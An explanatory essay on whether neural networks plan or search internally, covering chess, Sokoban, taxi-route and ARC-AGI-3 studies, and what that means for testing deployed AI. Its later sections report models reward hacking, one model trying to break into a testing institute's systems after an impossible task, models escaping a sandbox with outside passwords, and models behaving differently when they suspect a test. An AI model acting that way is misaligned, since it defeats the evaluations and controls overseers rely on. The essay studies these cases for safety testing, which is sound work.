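Sokoban favors search more than most tasks do. Mistakes are often irreversible, the levels vary too much to memorize, and there are few simple rules for judging whether a push is safe. The network also reuses its layers, which eases the limits on computation that Vendrov cited as an argument against internal search. But Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network that doesn't reuse its layers, so reuse may not be essential.

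### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not, assuming that such puzzles were likely to require looking ahead.

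In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Jenner and colleagues made a copy of each position and altered it slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They ran the network on both versions, then replaced the activations for one square in the original run with those from the altered copy.

At the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would end reduced the odds of the right first move by an average amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. For the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the equivalent drop was only to about 37 percent. A probe could also identify the player's second move in 92 percent of puzzles, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network.

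The network had therefore computed part of a later move before choosing its first. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives, as search requires. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

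The network may look ahead and still not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the right move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the player's second move in up to 79 percent of them, compared with 90 percent of the puzzles the network solved.

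In 87 percent of the failures, the solution involved sacrificing a piece, and the last layers tended to favor safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved.

These positions probably never occurred in training. The search program that produced the training data would have strongly favored the right move in nearly all of them, so the network was not simply following its training target. A usually helpful preference for safety seems to have overridden a correct calculation. In Luchins's water jar experiments, a practiced routine similarly kept people from using a solution they could probably have found. The full Leela engine, which adds a search program to the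 network, recovers many of the lost solutions when the search has enough time.

### Heuristics in arithmetic

Language models can appear to follow a general method when they are combining many narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues looked inside language models as they did arithmetic and found what they call a bag of heuristics. One neuron, for example, raised the probability of the answers "5", "05" and "005". The researchers classified it under two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results that match the pattern 005.

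Many rough rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 85. One rule favors answers from 120 to 139, another favors answers ending in 2, and a third favors multiples of 3. Only 132 satisfies all three, although no rule carries out the addition.

This counts against the idea that good performance requires a general method inside the network. It is weaker evidence about search, since adding two numbers does not involve comparing plans. Language models may also work differently on other tasks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyme words before writing the second line of a couplet, and that suppressing one of them made it end the line with another. This is planning over a few words, and Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the particular prompts studied. They consider it unresolved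 whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal.

### Taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, which had 4,580 intersections in their data. Each network predicted the next turn from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. One trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

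The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one. The table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

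A detour put the taxi in a new situation but did not change the streets or the goal. A driver with a route planner would have recomputed the route. The first two networks nearly always failed when detours changed as few as one turn in ten.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map seemed badly distorted, with streets running in impossible directions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that network's activations and came to a different conclusion. Their probes identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at another intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn from there.

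The network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping activation patterns. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network may then choose a turn that doesn't exist. In a test with frequent, deliberately unhelpful detours, strengthening the correct signal raised the success rate from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

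Beckmann and colleagues also found that the network favors turns that are legal at the current intersection and lead in the general direction of the destination, using what they call a goal compass. This is a heuristic that relies on an accurate map but does not compare whole routes.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the masses and the distance. For each of five samples of solar systems, they used a program to find the formula that best fitted the network's answers. The program found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them did not include distance. It found the correct law every time for a comparison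 model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The planets moved as before, but the network's task had changed, and what it had learned for the old task helped little with the new one. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaved as if it had learned separate heuristics for different tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the network received positions. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead supplied ordinary coordinates and added noise during training. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

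A network given 100 past positions learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, while a network given only two represented the force that Newton's law describes. A probe's predictions of the force had an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the two-position network, where 1 is a perfect fit, and about 0.9 for the 100-position network. Yet the 100-position network predicted familiar orbits more accurately.

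Predicting a planet's path from an ellipse is like following an inherited routine that suits its old conditions. If another star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and a rule based on forces would have a better chance of predicting its path. Liu and colleagues expect something similar but did not test it. The orbit networks also don't choose actions, so these studies bear on whether networks learn the right world model, not whether they search with it.

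### Whether the networks that plan generalize further

Beckmann and colleagues' taxi study provides the clearest comparison of several networks' internals and their performance in unfamiliar conditions. The table shows how many intersections the probes could reliably identify and how often each network reached its destination despite detours. In the detour test, unhelpful turns replaced about three quarters of the network's own until it had just enough moves left to finish.

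| Network | Intersections identified | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes, with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller network also trained to predict its next internal state | 99.9% | 78.5% |

All three original networks had a working goal compass, but only the random-walk network also had a good map. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the network in the second row was as large as the one in the third. The random-walk networks had more training examples, which covered places that an efficient taxi would never visit. The comparison therefore supports an explanation based on varied experience and an accurate world model, and it gives no sign that internal search was necessary.

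The studies that found planning don't include this kind of comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues examined both the plans and the performance on larger grids, but had no equally good Sokoban network that didn't plan. Sandmann and colleagues studied look-ahead in positions that were probably new to Leela, but chose puzzles in which an earlier layer had already found the answer, so their results can't show how often look-ahead succeeds in unfamiliar positions.

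A better test would be to train many networks on the same Sokoban levels, select those that do equally well on ordinary levels, and see whether the ones with clearer internal plans do better on altered levels. Even a positive result might not apply to other tasks. A taxi in Manhattan can usually reach its destination by heading roughly toward it, but in Sokoban, pushing a box straight toward the nearest target can make the puzzle unsolvable.

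## Deployed AI systems in unfamiliar situations

The Sokoban and taxi networks each learned one task. A language model learns from a large share of what people have written, and its users then bring it problems its developers never saw. It inherits an enormous number of routines, some useful and some mistaken. For example, it can repeat a recipe or a software fix that worked for other people without ever having tried it.

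### Language models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know but loses most of the detail, and a language model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of that paper, describes a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

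Farrell and colleagues apply Henrich's thesis about culture to machines, but they give individuals a larger role. They argue that culture is worth copying only because people also observe a changing world, revise their ideas about it and come up with new goals. Individual learners have much the same role in Rogers's model. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues judged that AI systems were still very far from having these abilities. They also expected large models to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations, because training rewards a model for matching its data on average.

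An earlier experiment seemed to support them. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compared children with AI models on problems that called for an unusual tool. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to trace. According to Psyche's *New experiments show that very young children are better at solving creative puzzles*, 85 percent of children and 95 percent of adults picked the teapot. The five AI models picked it from about 8 to 76 percent of the time, and often chose the ruler.

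We would expect a system that follows associations in its training data to choose the ruler. But choosing the teapot takes very little search, because the heuristic "match the shape of the tool to the shape you want" gives the same answer. The experiment tested whether the models could set aside a familiar association, and in 2023 most could not. Yiu concluded at the time that such models could summarize conventional wisdom but could not evaluate or improve on it as a young human can (*Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Association for Psychological Science).

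Models have since improved on conventional wisdom in several fields, so that conclusion no longer holds. The broader view still has supporters. *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay by Farrell and Shalizi, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The disagreement depends partly on what people count as the system. A trained network that only continues text is much like a library. Unlike a library, the same network connected to a computer can run a program, detect that its guess was wrong and try again.

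### Games without instructions

The researcher François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well AI systems handle tasks that are new to them. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of 135 small, handmade turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

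ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays by two leading models of that spring, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Often a model identified what an action did but not how to use it. For example, it identified that a button rotated a bucket but failed to infer that it should turn the bucket before dipping it in paint. The models also repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones such as Tetris, Sokoban and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. Burke and Wills did much the same when they prepared nardoo like European flour.

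In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite having a wrong idea of what a click did. The second level required the real rule, but the model kept its mistaken one and never recovered. Both models were forming hypotheses and plans in words, but they were planning with a bad world model, so a lack of search can't be the whole explanation.

Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 96 percent or more, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100. Much of the rise came from better models, but the scores also depend heavily on what a model can retain between moves.

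ARC Prize tests models in two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it can use its provider's memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table shows results for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

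| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, more reasoning usually helped a lot, although the model did better with none than with a little. When its earlier work was preserved, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, though scores so close to 100 percent left little room for improvement. The model scored 96.7 percent with its earlier work and no reasoning effort, far above the 62.7 percent it scored in the standard setup with maximum effort. In the standard setup, the model was probably using at least some of its reasoning to replace earlier work it had lost. On the games it solved in both setups, it also used 49 percent fewer tokens, or fragments of text, when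 it kept its earlier work.

Other models show the same dependence on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent with memory features, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2 percent.

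Blind trial and error in the games can't explain this success. With memory features and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that stumbled on solutions would have needed far more. But the test counts only moves in the game, so it would miss any search in the model's reasoning, such as comparing a hundred plans before playing a single short one. The results are good evidence that the model learned the rules and used them, but weaker evidence of how it used them.

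Broad training had already given the networks in XLand a general routine for exploring. It may have done the same here, since developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 for months and anyone can play its public games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports similar doubts. On a private set of puzzles, the gains were narrower, and models did worse on those that combined rules in less familiar ways.

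Doing well on a range of still puzzles clearly wasn't enough to do well on the games. The first two ARC-AGI tests use still puzzles, in which a system sees some examples of a rule and applies it to a new picture. ARC Prize reports that a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5 and 81.7 percent on these tests but only 2.55 percent on the games. A still puzzle shows all the information at the start, while a player of the games has to gather it during play.

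ARC-AGI-3 also has limits that apply to every model. Its games always respond to an action in the same way, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Search in writing and in programs

GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it plans. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which a line such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists the next steps in order. When the testers let it run its own code, it also wrote programs to search for solutions. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added a second for combat and a third for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

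This search runs in an ordinary program, like a chess engine's search, but the model wrote the program itself. The network had to recognize that a maze solver would help, write one and detect when its predictions were wrong, but it didn't have to contain a maze solver itself. Together, the network and its programs come fairly close to Wentworth's general-purpose search, because they can produce a planner for a game they have just encountered.

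Some developers build this procedure into the system from the start. Retrodict, a program listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, records every screen and requires the model to show that a proposed rule reproduces everything seen so far before it can make another move. That check would have caught some of the models' mistakes in the spring, when they kept theories that their own past moves contradicted. For static puzzles, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the refinement loop the main advance of that year. In this loop, a system repeatedly revises a program for one puzzle in response to feedback. Like a community that improves its tools over centuries, a refinement loop selects by results, but it does so in minutes and for one problem.

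Search programs written by people can be much less flexible. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the technology news site The Decoder reported that a model using handmade supporting software scored 97.1 percent on a game that suited the software and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

Claude's attack on HAWK came from a long search on a problem where nobody knew the answer. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a United States standard. Cryptographers had reviewed it in two rounds over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours, and The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic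 algorithms* put the cost at about $100,000.

Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore divides the work by $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion. No production system used HAWK, so the attack put nobody's data at risk.

A stored routine can't explain this result, because no earlier attack was as good. The model had to try ideas, discard those that failed and develop those that worked. It did most of this searching itself, but a person kept it on the problem. Willison (2026) quotes prompts from the work on HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The researcher complained that models tend to think such problems are impossible and don't try, insisted on a result worth publishing, and at one point refused to let the model switch to different targets.

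The 60 hours and the two years also aren't directly comparable. The reviewers had other work, and they had to judge the whole scheme rather than look for one better attack. Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well, because the rules never change and a system can often check an idea without waiting for real-world results. A cook who wonders whether a shorter way of preparing cassava is safe may have to wait years to find out.

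In all these examples, much of the search leaves a record in notes, programs or written reasoning. Such records are becoming a less reliable guide to what a model did, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The lack of visible reasoning doesn't show whether the search has moved into the network or training has replaced some of it with better heuristics, as when MuZero's network learned from searches and could then do without most of them.

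### Driverless cars and closed freeways

Driverless cars meet unfamiliar situations in traffic, where they can't always try again. In its public safety report, Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, divides driving into perceiving the surroundings, predicting what other road users will do and planning the car's path from those predictions. In a later account, from December 2025, Waymo describes a large learned model that generates paths and a separate layer of software that checks them. Waymo's cars therefore plan, but Waymo doesn't say in these accounts how many alternatives a car compares at each moment.

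In November 2026, Fortune reported that several Waymo cars had entered a freeway construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

A closed freeway resembles the closed bridge in the commuter example. The lanes may look much as they did the day before, but they no longer lead where they used to. A car that represents them as open will plan a route into the construction zone that would make sense if they were open. A car that represents the patrol cars as ordinary obstacles will look for a way around them, and the better it plans, the more likely it is to find one. We can't tell from the reported events whether the cars failed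 to see the closure, misunderstood it or planned badly, but having a planner didn't prevent the failure. This is evidence against the idea that search is enough, but not against the weaker claim that good driving requires some search.

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. In more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

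A system can be much safer than people on average and still do strange things in rare conditions. Most of those miles were presumably ordinary driving, and a car that enters a closure without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash figures. Strange cases are also more likely to make the news, much as disasters are more likely to enter the historical record.

### Breaking down and pursuing the wrong goal

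If a system's competence comes from heuristics, unfamiliar conditions should mostly make it clumsy. The chess network played weak moves on crowded boards, and the taxi networks lost their way after a few detours. An internal optimizer could instead pursue the wrong goal skillfully, like the maze system that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which navigates to red objects rather than doors. That would usually be worse, because the system would keep overcoming obstacles, including any that people put in its way.

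Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* when the system learned from a correct score. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the network earned points only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

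The scoring correctly rewarded getting the coin. But getting to the end earned the same points in every training level, so nothing in training favored going for the coin over going to the end. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

CoinRun is often used as a warning about internal optimizers, but the network trained on it may not have been one. The heuristic "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same behavior without any internal goal. One could test this with a level where the only route to the end goes left for a while. A system that followed the heuristic would get stuck against a wall, while one that planned to reach the end would turn around. A system can therefore act skillfully and appear to have the wrong goal without searching internally, at least in easy environments. It is harder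 to explain with simple rules how a system could keep pursuing a wrong goal through obstacles that each need a different response.

Language models now provide examples with more varied obstacles. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat. It wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that no damage resulted.

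The impossible test was a new situation, and the model responded to it with considerable skill. It seems to have pursued "get a pass" instead of "solve the problem", two goals that usually lead to the same behavior when a problem has a solution. Unlike with CoinRun, however, nobody has established that the model's training score was correct. If training had sometimes rewarded cheating, the model would have learned what it was rewarded for.

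*Reward hacking* means exploiting gaps in a scoring system, and some current models do it far more often than others. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the most capable models, so skill in new situations doesn't have to come with frequent reward hacking. How developers train a model seems to strongly affect how often it reward hacks.

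### Competence without a single goal

A system could also fall between a bundle of rules and a system that pursues one objective. It could have several aims, each active in different situations, with some ability to plan for each and no overall goal that ranks them. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that neural networks would contain a mixture like this.

In a small example from the same research as CoinRun, a network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined the network in 2023 and concluded that it pursued more than one goal, depending on the context. They found 11 grids of activations that tracked the cheese's position. Changing these sent the network toward other places in the maze, but only some of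 the time. A network with one cleanly stored goal should have been easier to redirect.

Anthropic's tests of its own models also fit this pattern. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The models could solve most of the more than 1,800 scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

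A model that cared only about completing its task should have tried to escape nearly every time it saw a way to do so, and one that cared only about staying inside should never have tried. Rates in between suggest competing tendencies whose balance depends on the details of the scenario. But the percentages alone can't rule out that a model didn't notice the way out, or that it had a single goal and judged that escaping was sometimes too risky.

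### What each explanation implies for testing

A company that expects heuristics to break down should test its system in as wide a range of conditions as it can and record how often it fails. A system can pass many tests and still fail often in use. If it fails in 0.3 percent of cases, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests, but it will fail about 3,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day. These figures hold only if the tests resemble later use. KataGo played an enormous number of games before anyone found its weakness, so testers also need to search deliberately for cases where the system fails, preferably with a program trained to find them.

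Random tests are even less useful for detecting a wrong goal. Suppose the intended goal and the learned one call for different actions in one situation out of 10,000. Trying 1,000 situations at random gives a tester less than a 10 percent chance of finding one where they differ. A tester who suspects a particular wrong goal can build such a situation directly, as Langosco's group did by moving the coin, but the tester has to think of that goal first. Studies of a network's activations could suggest which goals to test for, but so far researchers have traced goals in detail mainly in small networks.

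A system that plans might also recognize a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, and says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. It also makes the fall in sandbox escapes from 39 to 3.1 percent harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 may have become less inclined to escape, or more inclined to behave well when it suspects a test. The second could happen without scheming if the model had learned a heuristic for situations that look like tests, just as people drive more carefully behind a police car. Besides these tests, Anthropic relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and studies of the models' internals.

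If a system has several aims, good behavior in one setting is weaker evidence of how it will behave in another. A model that refuses to cheat on a programming test might still cheat when negotiating a price or running a laboratory instrument. There may be no single true goal for testers to discover, which makes testing more work. But a system without one overriding goal also seems less likely to pursue the same harmful plan everywhere, so a problem in one setting may stay there.

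When the search happens in notes, written reasoning or added programs, a test of the network alone can badly underestimate what people will be able to do with it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change in how it kept its work, with no change to the model. A company that tests such a model without memory but releases it with memory has tested a different system from the one its customers use, and the same is true if customers later connect the model to new tools. If the search hasn't moved into the network, a company can also use limits on memory, tools and time as safety measures, and adjust them without retraining the model.

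Testing before release can't cover conditions that don't exist yet. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, treats audits before release as one part of oversight, along with monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Waymo's withdrawal from the freeways is an example of the later stages. After people noticed its cars doing something unexpected, the company stopped freeway rides but kept its cars driving in the cities. This approach works when the failure is visible and the system does not conceal it.
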